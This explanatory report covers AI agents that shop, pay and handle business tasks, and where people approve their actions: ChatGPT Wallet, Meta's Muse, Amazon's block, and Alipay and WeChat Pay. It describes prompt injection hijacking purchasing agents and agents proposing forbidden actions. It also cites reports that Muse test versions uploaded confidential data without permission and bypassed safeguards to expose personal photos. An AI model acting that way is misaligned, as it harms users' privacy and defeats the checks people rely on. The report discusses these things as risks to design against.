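# AI agents in commerce, infrastructure and government: what is deployed and where people still approve

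## What an AI agent does and where a person can approve it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out several steps with tools, such as searching a catalogue and then placing an order. Companies and public bodies now use agents to pay merchants, negotiate with suppliers, book freight, process bank paperwork, help run power and telecom networks and handle government cases. How much an agent does alone varies widely by use. Some agents wait for a person before every payment, while others work within limits that someone set weeks earlier. A human checkpoint is any point at which a person can or must decide whether an agent's action goes ahead or, if already taken, stands.

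There is no settled definition of an AI agent. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, acknowledges this in its guidance for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework lists only common features of agents, which plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

### The working cycle

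An agent starts from a goal in ordinary language, such as "keep the supply cupboard stocked". Its model writes a plan to check the stock, compare it with normal use, look up prices and place an order. The model then calls a tool by outputting a structured request, such as a database query, which ordinary software executes. The result comes back as text, and the model uses it to choose the next step. If the usual brand of paper is out of stock, the agent may look for another brand or ask what to do. The cycle repeats until the model judges that the goal is met or the run reaches a cap on time, cost or number of steps. An agent can affect only what its tools allow, so one that can read the stock list but has no payment tool cannot buy anything, however capable its model.

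The same office could reorder paper with a fixed workflow program that orders ten boxes from a named supplier if fewer than five remain on the first Monday of the month. A programmer wrote every branch of that program, so if the brand is unavailable, it either fails or follows a branch written for that case. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance controls the models and tools, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps. A program can therefore contain a language model and still be a workflow. Many products combine the two, and IMDA describes most company deployments as fixed rules with some autonomy.

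This difference matters to anyone who has to approve such a system, because even after they have watched many runs, the next one may take a path they haven't seen. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) ran a prototype 50 times on each of three tasks and counted the different paths the agents took in 25 of the runs on each task. They found 25 different paths on each of the supply-chain and emergency-response tasks, and 22 on the research task.

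A chatbot only gives answers. If an office manager asks one which toner is cheapest, she still places the order herself, so nothing is bought unless she decides to buy it. An agent with an ordering tool can place the order for her, even if she uses it through the same chat window.

### Agents that deal with other agents

In an agent-to-agent system, agents deal with other agents to complete a task. Within one firm, a stock agent might report that toner is low, a purchasing agent might choose the supplier and a payment agent might pay. The firm sets all three agents' permissions and can read their logs and switch them off. Its main concern is that one agent's error will spread to the others. IMDA gives the example of an invented inventory figure that leads later steps to reorder far too much or too little stock. A firm's agents can also work against each other, as when a support agent offers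 refunds to close complaints quickly and a revenue-protection agent blocks the refunds.

When a buyer's purchasing agent asks a supplier's sales agent for a quote, the two agents serve parties with opposed interests, and neither firm can inspect the other's software. This makes the outcome harder to test beforehand. The supplier's message may contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the buyer's agent (a "prompt injection"), and the buyer's reply may reveal the most the buyer would pay. Luo and Leon-Garcia therefore place a check on messages in both directions at the firm's boundary. The drug company MSD is more cautious. According to its case study in IMDA's framework, it confines the agents in its vendors' products to those vendors' own systems by default.

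It is also harder to determine who is responsible for the whole chain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that hands out tasks among the agents. That works inside one firm, but two firms that trade through their agents may not share such a layer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so a user's approval may not come from a person.

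### Four kinds of checkpoint on one order

Feng and colleagues grade agents by the user's role, which ranges from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They treat the grade as a design decision, so even a very capable agent can be designed to ask before each step. For orders and payments, it is more useful to classify by when the person decides, which gives four kinds of checkpoint. One example can show how they differ. An agent that keeps an office supplied has prepared a $400 order for paper and toner.

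Under per-action approval, a person confirms each action before it takes effect. The agent reads the stock list, chooses the goods and fills the basket on its own, but it cannot pay until the office manager approves the order. She receives a message with the supplier, the items, the total and buttons to approve or reject. She has a fair chance of noticing a wrong total or an unfamiliar supplier, but she is unlikely to notice that the agent misread the stock list and ordered toner when the cupboard still holds a year's supply, because the message doesn't include the stock list. People also miss errors that the message does show because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

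This kind of approval can also loosen without anyone quite deciding that it should. In CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese company Tencent, a developer's permission to edit files lasts for the session, and permission to run commands can become permanent for a project or command. After the first click, the developer is closer to approving actions in advance than to approving each one.

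Advance authorisation makes such permission explicit. The manager sets limits, say office supplies only, from two named suppliers, at most $500 a month until December, and the agent acts alone within them. When the $400 order goes out, she sees at most a receipt. A mistaken order still goes through if it is within the limits, such as toner for a printer the office no longer owns. The wording of a limit can matter more than its size. If the limit is $500 per order instead of per month, an agent caught in a loop can place the same $400 order five times in an afternoon and spend $2,000 without exceeding it.

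In payments, a user may set the limits in a mandate, a signed digital record of what they have authorised. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, describes a similar arrangement for its payroll agent in a case study published by IMDA. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, caps expense claims and limits the total bank transfer. The company says secure hardware blocks any action outside those terms. The limit on the total would not by itself catch two salaries swapped between employees.

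With exception review, the agent acts alone on routine cases and passes unusual or high-value ones to a person. Suppose the manager reviews any order above $1,000, any new supplier and any quantity more than twice the usual. She never sees the $400 order. A $1,400 order reaches her with the reason for the referral, whereas a spending limit would have blocked it. Errors that look routine still get through, such as a slightly inflated price every month or a $1,200 purchase that the agent splits into three orders of $400. Luo and Leon-Garcia allow for referrals triggered by checkpoints in the system's specification and for requests that an agent makes when it encounters uncertainty, but a model that is wrong and confident will not make such a request.

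Monitoring means that a person watches agents at work, or audits them afterwards, and can stop them or reverse what they have done. For example, the $400 order goes out on Tuesday, and the manager finds it on Friday in a list of forty others. The agent could do anything its tools allowed, so any sort of error can get through at first, and the manager has to spot it while the supplier still accepts returns. Where one person oversees many agents, her main control is the switch that turns them off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places this arrangement at the far end of its scale of autonomy.

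Real deployments mix the kinds. Dayos, a business-automation company, told IMDA how it sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Typical request | What the agent does | Human checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password reset | Resolves it with the employee who asked | Audit of a sample every two weeks |
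| 30% | Failed connection between systems | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix | An engineer approves before anything runs |
| 10% | Security change | Nothing | People do the work |

An error in a password reset may go uncorrected for two weeks, or permanently if the sample misses it. Dayos accepts this risk because it can reverse every action in that group.

Human approval only works if the agent cannot skip it. An instruction such as "ask before paying" is weak protection because the agent may lose track of it or an attacker may persuade the agent to ignore it. IMDA advises companies to enforce approval in the surrounding software where they can. Luo and Leon-Garcia tested this approach by showing every agent all the tools while control software limited what each agent was permitted to do. In 25 supply-chain runs, the agents proposed 86 forbidden actions, and none took effect. A script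 approved every request for human review, so the experiment is evidence that software can restrain an agent, but it did not test how well a person would judge the requests.

### Why amount, reversibility and legal effect decide

Approving everything stops being practical quite early. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls it impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions, and would have deployers place human decisions according to risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* puts the choice in economic terms: the right level of autonomy is the one at which expected harm and the cost of review balance. For a single order, a rough version of that test is that approval pays when

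p × L × (1 − r) × d > c

where p is the probability that the order is wrong, L the loss if it is, r the share of the loss that the firm can recover, d the share of errors that the approver catches and c the cost of her time.

Suppose 2% of orders are wrong and worthless, and five minutes of the manager's time costs $5. If the $400 order can't be returned and she catches every error, approval saves $8 on average, so it is worth her time. It isn't worth her time if the supplier refunds 90%, which cuts the saving to 80 cents, or if there are no refunds but she catches only half the errors, which cuts it to $4. For a $40,000 order, approval saves $80 on average even with the 90% refund, if she catches every error.

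A larger purchase risks a larger loss. Software can also reliably check whether an amount exceeds a limit, whereas deciding whether a purchase is sensible takes judgement. The ease of this check probably explains much of the popularity of spending thresholds.

Whether an action can be undone can matter more than the amount involved, as the refund case shows. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats human approval as a design choice and reversibility as a property of the action itself. A firm can still rely on one in place of the other. At the middle level of autonomy in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an action must have human approval, be reversible, or come with some way to limit the damage.

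The formula works poorly for actions with legal effect, because the loss can be much larger than the price. A contract or a sale gives another party rights, and the buyer may need that party's consent to get out of it. IMDA counts both among the changes that are hard to undo, and separately recommends human approval for actions that may trigger liability. An email that accepts a three-year supply contract costs nothing to send, so it would not trigger a spending threshold. A firm that relies on spending thresholds also needs rules based on the type of action.

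### Why counts of agents mislead

Companies often report the size of a deployment as a number of agents. According to the Hong Kong financial news service etnet (2026), Gu Shu, the chairman of Agricultural Bank of China, told a financial forum in Shanghai on 18 June 2026 that some banks report several hundred agents and others ten thousand or more. He said the gap exists mainly because there is no common definition of an agent, which makes it hard to tell where any bank stands. He also distinguished agents that perform a single function in a fixed process, which he would turn into reusable standard parts, from agents that plan and decide for themselves. Many of the first kind would count as workflows under the distinction drawn earlier.

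Even with an agreed definition of an agent, it would be unclear whether to count agents or systems. The software company Stability Solutions describes its internal system as 26 agents, and the accounting firm PwC has a report-drafting application in Singapore that consists of three. Each could equally well be counted as one system. A count also leaves out how many orders or cases the agents handle and how many of those a person approves.

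Autonomy scales do not resolve this, because they can use the same label for different roles. Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for the user, whom a largely self-directed agent asks for advice. In a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, the consultant is an AI that acts only when a person calls on it.

Surveys avoid the counting problem by asking about firms. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their employer was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Much of the scaling at large organisations may be in programming, since 31% of respondents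 there reported scaling coding agents.

The reported effect of AI on profit has not grown with adoption. In the same survey, 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same share as in 2025. Only about 6% said both that AI contributed 5% or more of those earnings and that it produced significant value. These percentages cover firms of every size and all uses of AI, including chatbots, so they do not measure how many of the large firms scaling agents earn anything from those agents.

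## ChatGPT Wallet: approval of every purchase in the United States

ChatGPT Wallet is a payment feature that OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026. It lets OpenAI's agents pay online shops with a user's card, but only after the user has approved each purchase. OpenAI built the wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It works only in "dots", the always-on agents OpenAI unveiled in late September, and not in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

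### One purchase, step by step

A user who wants her dot to buy a desk lamp for under $100 first has to add a card, which she does once. According to Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card*, she enters the number in a secure form, never in the chat, and her bank may ask for a one-time verification. If she fails it, the card presumably isn't added to the wallet. Tyagi's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex* reports that OpenAI accepts no virtual cards at launch and takes eligible Chase cards only from the primary account holder.

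The dot then searches, chooses a lamp and fills a basket on the shop's website. The shop can stop the purchase here, and may do so by accident, because many websites treat any automated visitor as a threat. In its *Commerce Partner Playbook*, OpenAI asks merchants to set their firewalls to recognise Web Bot Auth, which lets a bot sign its requests so that a website can verify who sent them. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) points out that retailers that tuned their defences to stop automated checkout now have to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones. The signature helps them do this, but it doesn't show that the user wants this lamp.

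Once the basket is ready, the dot has to wait for her approval. She sees the merchant, items, total and card, and the shipping and recurring-payment terms where available. Recurring terms deserve the closest reading, since approving a subscription once can lead to months of charges. She can reject the purchase if the total is wrong or the shop looks unfamiliar. As with the office manager's toner, she is less likely to notice the dot's earlier mistakes, such as overlooking a better lamp at half the price.

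If she agrees, she confirms with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. An agent can't produce this confirmation by generating text, and it is good evidence that the phone's owner gave the approval, though not that she read the screen. The Paypers reports that each approval also creates a record of what she authorised the agent to buy. That record could matter if she later disputes the charge.

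The payment network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, only after she approves. *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Wallet to enable purchases through AI agents* (News, 2026) describes each token as specific to one transaction. The dot uses the token to pay through the shop's usual checkout, and the charge goes to the real card, whose number neither the dot nor the shop receives. A web page with hidden instructions might hijack the dot, but the dot still couldn't pay from the wallet before she approves, because it would have no token. The same instructions could put the wrong lamp in the basket, and her review is the main defence against that.

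The bank that issued her card still decides whether to authorise the charge, as it would if she had typed in the number herself. The card network assesses the transaction too. Either may suspect fraud, particularly if its software has processed few purchases by agents.

The shop's fraud software may still decline the payment or cancel the order after both the user and her bank have agreed to it. OpenAI is working with fraud-prevention companies such as Forter and Riskified, and with the payment processors Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe, to help their systems recognise genuine purchases by agents. CIOL (2026) warns that the user can't assume she has bought anything until the shop confirms the order.

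If the lamp arrives broken, she deals with the shop, which is still responsible for returns and customer service. She also keeps her card's usual protections for eligible disputes. If the lamp works but doesn't suit the room, the charge is harder to dispute because she approved the purchase.

### A small launch and a plan to ask less often

OpenAI restricts the wallet to subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, a paid plan. They must be at least 18, live in the United States, and have a US billing address and an eligible US-issued card. The company says that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, but that figure includes people who cannot use the wallet. UA.News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-agent purchases*, citing the broadcaster CNBC, says that OpenAI and American Express want to test the system in a controlled environment. The wallet is therefore closer to a public trial than to a mass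 service, although the purchases are real.

OpenAI expects that users will eventually authorise purchases in advance by setting a spending limit, a category of goods or a time period, and that agents will buy within those terms without asking again. The company says this would need stronger safeguards, built on the same biometric checks and authorisation records, and it has given no date. Business Today describes spending limits as already available, but Tyagi, CIOL and CNA all describe them as a future feature.

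The user would then no longer see the actual item before the agent pays. According to CIOL, this could matter if the price goes up, a preferred shop runs out or a substitute is unsuitable. A secure token would not prevent these problems, since the payment itself would be valid.

For now, OpenAI takes no share of the purchases, but Engadget expects that to change (*You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*, 2026). If it does, OpenAI will earn more when users complete more purchases, and some users will give up at each approval screen. This is a reason to watch how strict the promised safeguards turn out to be.

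### Instant Checkout, the first attempt

The wallet is OpenAI's second attempt at selling through ChatGPT. The first, Instant Checkout, launched on 29 September 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT, in a radical shift* (2025). It opened to far more people than the wallet did. According to The Mobile Indian's *OpenAI Announces Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Parental Controls Also Debut*, US users on the free, Plus and Pro plans could buy from US sellers on Etsy, an online marketplace for crafts, and more than a million merchants on the e-commerce platform Shopify were to follow.

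A user who asked ChatGPT for product suggestions could tap "Buy" beside one, then confirm the order, shipping and payment details without leaving the chat. Finextra's *OpenAI and Stripe team on ChatGPT payments* explains that Stripe then issued a token valid only for that merchant and that basket's total. ChatGPT sent the token to the merchant's system through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard OpenAI and Stripe had developed together. The merchant accepted or declined the order and paid a small fee on completed purchases. At launch, users could buy only one item at a time.

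In March 2026 OpenAI dropped this model and relaunched ChatGPT's shopping features around finding and comparing products. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* says Instant Checkout flopped, and PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* concludes that signing up merchants doesn't mean shoppers will buy inside an agent. Fortune (2026) notes that the feature worked only with selected merchants. Josef (2026), in *OpenAI’s agentic commerce shift*, calls the new approach more scalable because merchants keep control of the checkout. He writes for Checkout.com, a payment company that benefits from that arrangement. These explanations are compatible, since low demand and a limited choice of shops could each have caused the other.

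Instant Checkout is unlikely to have failed because it required the user's approval, since its successor, the wallet, requires just as much. OpenAI changed what merchants have to do. Instant Checkout needed them to accept orders through a new protocol, whereas a dot uses the same web checkout as a human customer. CIOL reports that merchants don't have to build a plugin or redesign that checkout. But the dot has to get past the defences that merchants built to keep bots out.

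### Meta's Muse: approval in the chat

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, two months before ChatGPT Wallet. Muse runs in its own browser in Meta's cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout* reports that Muse returns to the user when it needs approval, for example to send a message or complete a purchase.

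Payment goes through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. According to Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026), the user connects a Link account and approves the amount of each purchase in the conversation. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link, the payment uses a method the user has already saved. Elsewhere, Stripe issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. Meta has since added PayPal as another way to pay, according to Asianet Newsable's *PayPal Joins Meta's Muse Checkout Ecosystem*.

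ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its wallet is the first to let agents pay without seeing the user's real card details, but according to Stripe, Link already kept those details from Muse. Engadget considers the wallet's security check similar to the way Muse works, and both require the user to approve each action. A fingerprint adds protection if somebody else picks up an unlocked phone, but it does little for a user who approves the wrong item. Stripe also plans to add budgets that would do away with individual approvals, according to Exame, which found them listed as a future function on Link's own page.

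As a second check, a separate program called Sentinel must clear everything Muse sends to the internet and ask the user for consent when an action is sensitive. etailment's *Meta Muse* (2026) cites a Reuters report that test versions uploaded confidential information without permission before launch, and that in at least one case Muse bypassed its safeguards and exposed personal iCloud photos. The reported faults did not involve payments, but they show that purchase approval cannot prevent a leak that happens while the agent is still shopping.

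Muse is much larger than ChatGPT Wallet was at its launch, if Meta's figures are right. On an earnings call on 21 October 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse. Cadena 3's *Muse de Meta supera los 10 millones de usuarios, impulsando el comercio* says that this matches an earlier estimate by Sensor Tower, a market research firm. KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026) reports Meta's claim that about 25% of those people used Muse on any given day, which would be roughly 2.5 million.

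Meta's shopping figures are harder to interpret. wallstreet-online's *Meta liefert starke Zahlen* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of users already shop with Muse and that the average order exceeds $200. Cadena 3 refers to active users, and its wording could also mean that a quarter of those who shop have an average above $200. A quarter of everyone who set up Muse would be at least 2.5 million shoppers, while a quarter of the people active on a given day would be about 625,000. We can't calculate total sales from either number because the reports don't include how often people buy.

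Stripe said on 29 September that purchases by agents through Link had grown 38-fold in a month, but it did not publish their number or value. Much of the increase may have come from Muse, a large new customer that launched during that month.

OpenAI has not said how it plans to profit from shopping. Meta says it intends to keep Muse free for most users and take a percentage of transactions.

### Amazon's block: the merchant can refuse the agent

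Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse on the night of 20 September 2026, less than two weeks after Muse's launch. Bishop (2026) first reported the block in GeekWire's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the Amazon store from Muse, and Meta had declined. Anyone who now sends Muse to Amazon sees a warning that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*.

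The user's approval makes no difference here because the agent never produces a basket for her to approve. Barney Stacher, a retail consultant interviewed in Inside Retail's *Is Meta’s Muse the next big shopping tool?*, calls the shopper's permission and the retailer's permission separate issues. ChatGPT Wallet also needs both permissions.

Amazon says it blocked Meta's Muse agent because Meta did not ask first, and because Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and keep customers' login details. Meta replies that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without being able to see them. This partly answers the complaint about login details but not the one about identification. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who argues that outside services should respect a business's decision on whether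 to take part. She compares Muse to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, where she says businesses are normally required to opt in.

Amazon's own practice weakens this argument. Its shopping agent buys from other companies' websites, and Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that brands can opt out. Brands are therefore included by default, while Amazon wants to be left out of Muse unless it agrees. However, Amazon says that its agent identifies itself and that Muse does not.

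The Business Times expects the block to cost Amazon little in the short term, since most people use agents for research and not yet to buy. If more people start buying through them, agents could send customers to other shops, and Amazon would lose sales and advertising revenue. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave a different reason for caution in April 2026, saying that outside agents often got prices and other data wrong.

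Courts have not settled whether a shop can keep agents out. In 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, accusing it of disguising its shopping agents after Amazon had asked for their removal. A recent court ruling weakened Amazon's position under federal anti-hacking law, according to Digital Trends, but Amazon may still be able to rely on its terms of use as a contract. Amazon can also still use technical means to block agents that it can recognise.

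A Web Bot Auth signature can help a shop either admit an agent or turn it away, so OpenAI's agents may be easier to exclude than agents that pass for human visitors. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent, and plans to block Google* (2026) reports that Amazon intends to block OpenAI's agents as well as Google's. Engadget adds that Delta and United Airlines ban purchases by agents. But Ticketmaster lets Muse in, and the clothing chain Gap and the cosmetics chain Sephora have integrated it into their systems.

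### What the card networks expect

OpenAI's decision to ask for approval every time fits a forecast that Visa made five months earlier. In June 2026 the two companies announced that agents in OpenAI's products would be able to pay, in principle, at any of more than 175 million merchant locations that accept Visa. They had no product or launch date to show. Fortune reported that Forestell, a Visa executive, expected most transactions to involve a person at first because people would need time to trust agents with their shopping. The agent would send a notification, and the consumer would approve the purchase.

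As consumers approve more purchases without trouble, they may well become willing to let the agent buy without asking. But a user who has approved a hundred correct orders may also stop reading the screen, so a long run of approvals is weak evidence that she checked each order.

Banks have their own reasons to want a clear approval. WCCB Charlotte's *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT, letting AI agents shop* reports that they worry a customer might overspend, an agent might buy the wrong item, or a customer might deny having authorised a purchase. A biometric approval with a record of the basket is useful evidence when a customer denies authorising a purchase. If the agent bought the wrong item, the approval may count against the customer because it shows that she accepted the item.

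Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that Visa plans to let users set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, so that agents could eventually pay without a manual checkout each time. Visa would handle fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks (card payments that a bank reverses after a dispute). The check on every purchase in ChatGPT Wallet therefore looks like a choice OpenAI and its partners made for the launch rather than a lasting condition of using Visa's network. According to Forestell, Visa is also changing what its tokens record, to deal with purchases that go wrong even though the consumer's intent and the merchant's processing were both in order.

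Mastercard and American Express, the other two networks, have their own programmes. In a June comparison, Fortune described the agent features of Mastercard's programme, Agent Pay, as smaller in scale. It gave the example of a coffee shop that authorises an agent to buy web and advertising services for a launch. American Express introduced its programme in April 2026. According to Mastercard's developer guide, *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, American Express cardholders link particular agents to their accounts in the company's app, where they can manage those agents and review outstanding purchases outside the agent's own chat window.

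In the certification system that Mastercard's guidance describes, a merchant checks an agent's Web Bot Auth signature against a registry of agents that the networks have vetted, so it doesn't have to vet each one itself. A certified agent can still misread what its user asked for, and Mastercard says the usual chargeback and dispute rules apply. It also tells merchants to keep their normal fraud controls running, even for certified agents.

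## Alipay and WeChat Pay: agent payments in China

Alipay AI Pay, a service that lets AI agents pay from a user's Alipay account, is the largest consumer deployment of agent payments reported so far. Alipay is a Chinese payment app run by Ant Group, an affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba. Alipay says its app connects more than a billion consumers with over 80 million merchants. AI Pay launched in 2025, the year before ChatGPT Wallet launched. In both services, the user confirms an ordinary purchase before the agent pays. Alipay also lets users approve a purchase in advance for the agent to make later.

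### One bubble tea, step by step

Sing Tao Headline's *支付宝推中国首个AI Agent商业协定 可用对话购物 「付费仍由用户主导」* (2026) describes how a user orders a bubble tea through Qwen, Alibaba's chatbot app. Qwen uses her location to suggest drinks nearby, compares prices and applies any coupons. She taps "choose it" beside a drink and confirms the payment with Alipay without leaving the chat. Taobao Instant Commerce, Alibaba's fast-delivery service, handles the order. Zheng's *支付战争的三个新赛点* reports that Qwen handled a larger order in a public demonstration in January 2026, for 40 drinks with set flavours and delivery instructions.

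The three services exchange this information through the Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol, which Alipay and its partners published that month. It sets common formats for what the user has authorised, what the agent orders and how the payment goes through. A merchant that sets up one standard interface can take orders from any agent that follows the protocol.

Beijing Business Today's *AI重构大消费｜AI支付，从“我来付”到“帮我付”* (2026) lists the safeguards. Before the first purchase, the user must link her account and authorise the service by hand. At each payment, she proves who she is with her face, a fingerprint or a password. Alipay's risk software screens the transaction in real time and can stop it. Alipay promises compensation if something still goes wrong, with a slogan that translates roughly as "if you dare to pay, we dare to compensate".

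As with ChatGPT Wallet, the identity check does little to protect a user who confirms an order for the wrong drink. The slogan doesn't make clear whether Alipay would refund that order. If it would, the user has little reason to carefully check an order worth a few dollars, and Alipay has more reason to improve its software.

Qwen doesn't face the obstacle that Meta's Muse met at Amazon. In the bubble tea order, as Zheng points out, the goods, delivery, payment and after-sales service are all within Alibaba's ecosystem, so no outside shop has to grant the agent access. This makes the order easier to complete, but it also makes the order's success weak evidence of how well an agent can shop elsewhere.

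AI Pay has since spread beyond Qwen to the coffee chain Luckin, smart glasses, car systems and OpenClaw-style general-purpose agents, which carry out tasks across many services. BNE Intellinews' *China’s Alipay Launches AI Pay for Autonomous Agents* describes the same basic sequence for those agents: the user states a need, confirms the order and authorises payment. Users may have to confirm even very small purchases. Bocha, a Chinese search company, charges agents per use for its search results, and The Paypers' *Alipay launches AI payment product for agent commerce* reports that an agent waits for the user to accept the fee before it pays.

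### Confirming first, buying later

In May 2026 Alipay added delegated purchasing on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping app. According to The Paypers' *Alipay AI Pay launches delegated purchasing on Taobao*, a user who wants leggings below a certain price, for example, chooses the item and verifies her identity. AI Pay then creates an authorisation for that transaction alone, and the AI monitors the price and places the order when it falls below her limit.

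This is a narrow form of advance authorisation. It expires with the first purchase, so a faulty agent can't place five orders instead of one, as it could under the office manager's limit of $500 per order. But the user approves the purchase without knowing when the agent will make it. By the time the price falls, she may have bought leggings somewhere else or no longer want them.

The protocol also allows broader instructions. A user can set a time window, a maximum amount and a range of merchants, and the agent can then order while she is offline. Alipay gives flights and hotel rooms as examples, where a user may care more about catching a low price than choosing the exact offer. Alipay also plans to extend delegated purchasing to commuting, utility bills and repeat orders, without a timetable.

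Alipay introduced AI Wallet on 26 May 2026. It gives users one place in the app to manage agents' tasks before and during payment and to review spending afterwards. It adds little to an order the user has just confirmed, such as a bubble tea, but is more useful for a purchase that goes through while she is asleep. TechNode's *Alipay to launch an AI wallet agent for trusted AI payments* (2026) reports that Alipay also plans an agent to help users manage these payments, including recurring purchases.

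### What the transaction counts show

All the figures for AI Pay's transaction volume come from the company. On 13 February 2026, Alipay (2026) announced that the service had handled more than 120 million transactions in the past week. On 26 May, Alipay (2026) put the total since launch at 300 million. In *财经深一度｜当AI帮人决策“买单”，如何筑牢支付安全底线*, Wu (2026) reports that Ant's chief executive, Han Xinyi, told an industry forum in August that the total had passed 300 million by the end of June.

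The first two figures imply that use fell sharply after February. Excluding that week, about 180 million transactions remain for the period from the 2025 launch to late May. Even if all of them took place in the fourteen and a half weeks after the announcement, the average would be about 12 million a week, a tenth of the February figure. If the May total was rounded down from nearly 350 million, the average would still be below 16 million.

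The June figure, "over 300 million", is too vague to show how many transactions followed. It would fit a total of about 360 million, which another five weeks at 12 million a week would have produced, but also one that had barely grown. Five weeks at the February pace would have added 600 million. Alipay called its May total a record high, but a running total rises with every transaction.

Subsidies may explain the February peak, but the public evidence is inconclusive. Alipay did not mention discounts in its announcement. Qwen applies coupons automatically, so some of the orders probably carried one, and one would expect a promotion to produce a burst of orders followed by a steep fall. But the peak week also came just before Chinese New Year, when Qwen's ordering feature was only about a month old, so holiday demand or curiosity could have had a similar effect. The share of orders that were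 discounted, and the share of those buyers who later paid full price, would help distinguish these explanations.

Alipay also says that AI Pay passed 100 million users in February. If so, the average user had made at most about three transactions by late May. This suggests that many people were trying the service rather than using it regularly, although a smaller group may use it every day.

The service is also small by Alipay's own standards. In January, customers used Alipay Tap!, which lets them pay by holding a phone against a terminal, more than 100 million times a day. AI Pay's best reported week was only slightly larger than one day of Tap!. In The Business Times' *人工智能在支付领域的价值何在？*, a partner article from November 2026, Gary Liu of Ant International, Ant's overseas business, estimates that more than 90% of AI applications in payments improve tasks merchants already do, and that shopping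 by agents makes up a much smaller share. His company sells both tools for those tasks and agent payments, so he has no obvious reason to understate the share of agent shopping.

AI Pay is more than a pilot. Even a few million purchases a week would make it a large service in daily use. But the totals don't separate purchases that users chose and confirmed, such as drinks, from purchases that an agent made by itself, such as leggings.

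### WeChat Pay gives the agent a separate purse

WeChat Pay, Tencent's payment service, launched its AI card on 17 June 2026. The user transfers money from her main balance to a separate balance on the card and sets a spending limit. Tencent's public relations director, Zhang Jun, compared this to giving a friend money to run an errand. The first agent to support the card was WorkBuddy, Tencent's office assistant. In Zheng's example, an assistant from the local-services platform Meituan prepares an order for a group-buying deal, and the user confirms the charge on her phone.

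The separate balance limits her loss even if the confirmation fails. Suppose she keeps 5,000 yuan in her main account and puts 200 on the card. If hidden instructions on a web page hijack the agent and she approves the charge without reading it, she can lose at most 200 yuan before she tops up the card. The limit would not stop a bad order for 150 yuan, and to buy a flight she would usually have to move over enough money to make the risk large again.

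Alipay and WeChat Pay both ask for confirmation, but they handle the errors that get past it differently. Alipay relies on screening and a promise to compensate, which suits a service open to many outside agents. WeChat Pay limits the possible loss beforehand, which Beijing Business Today calls the more conservative approach. A WeChat Pay representative told the newspaper that user authorisation, separate funds and confirmation of every payment have to be solid before use can expand. That leaves room for the company to relax the confirmation requirement later.

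### The payment industry's convention

On 24 August 2026 the Payment and Clearing Association of China, a state-backed industry body, issued a self-regulatory convention on agent payments under the guidance of the People's Bank of China, the central bank. It is the country's first set of industry guidelines on the subject, according to Caixin Global's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026). The convention has 34 articles in eight chapters (Caixin, *智能体支付如何防风险？*, 2026). The association describes it as a flexible form of governance (Wu, *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》*, 2026). It is therefore not a law, and it is separate from China's national policy framework on agents.

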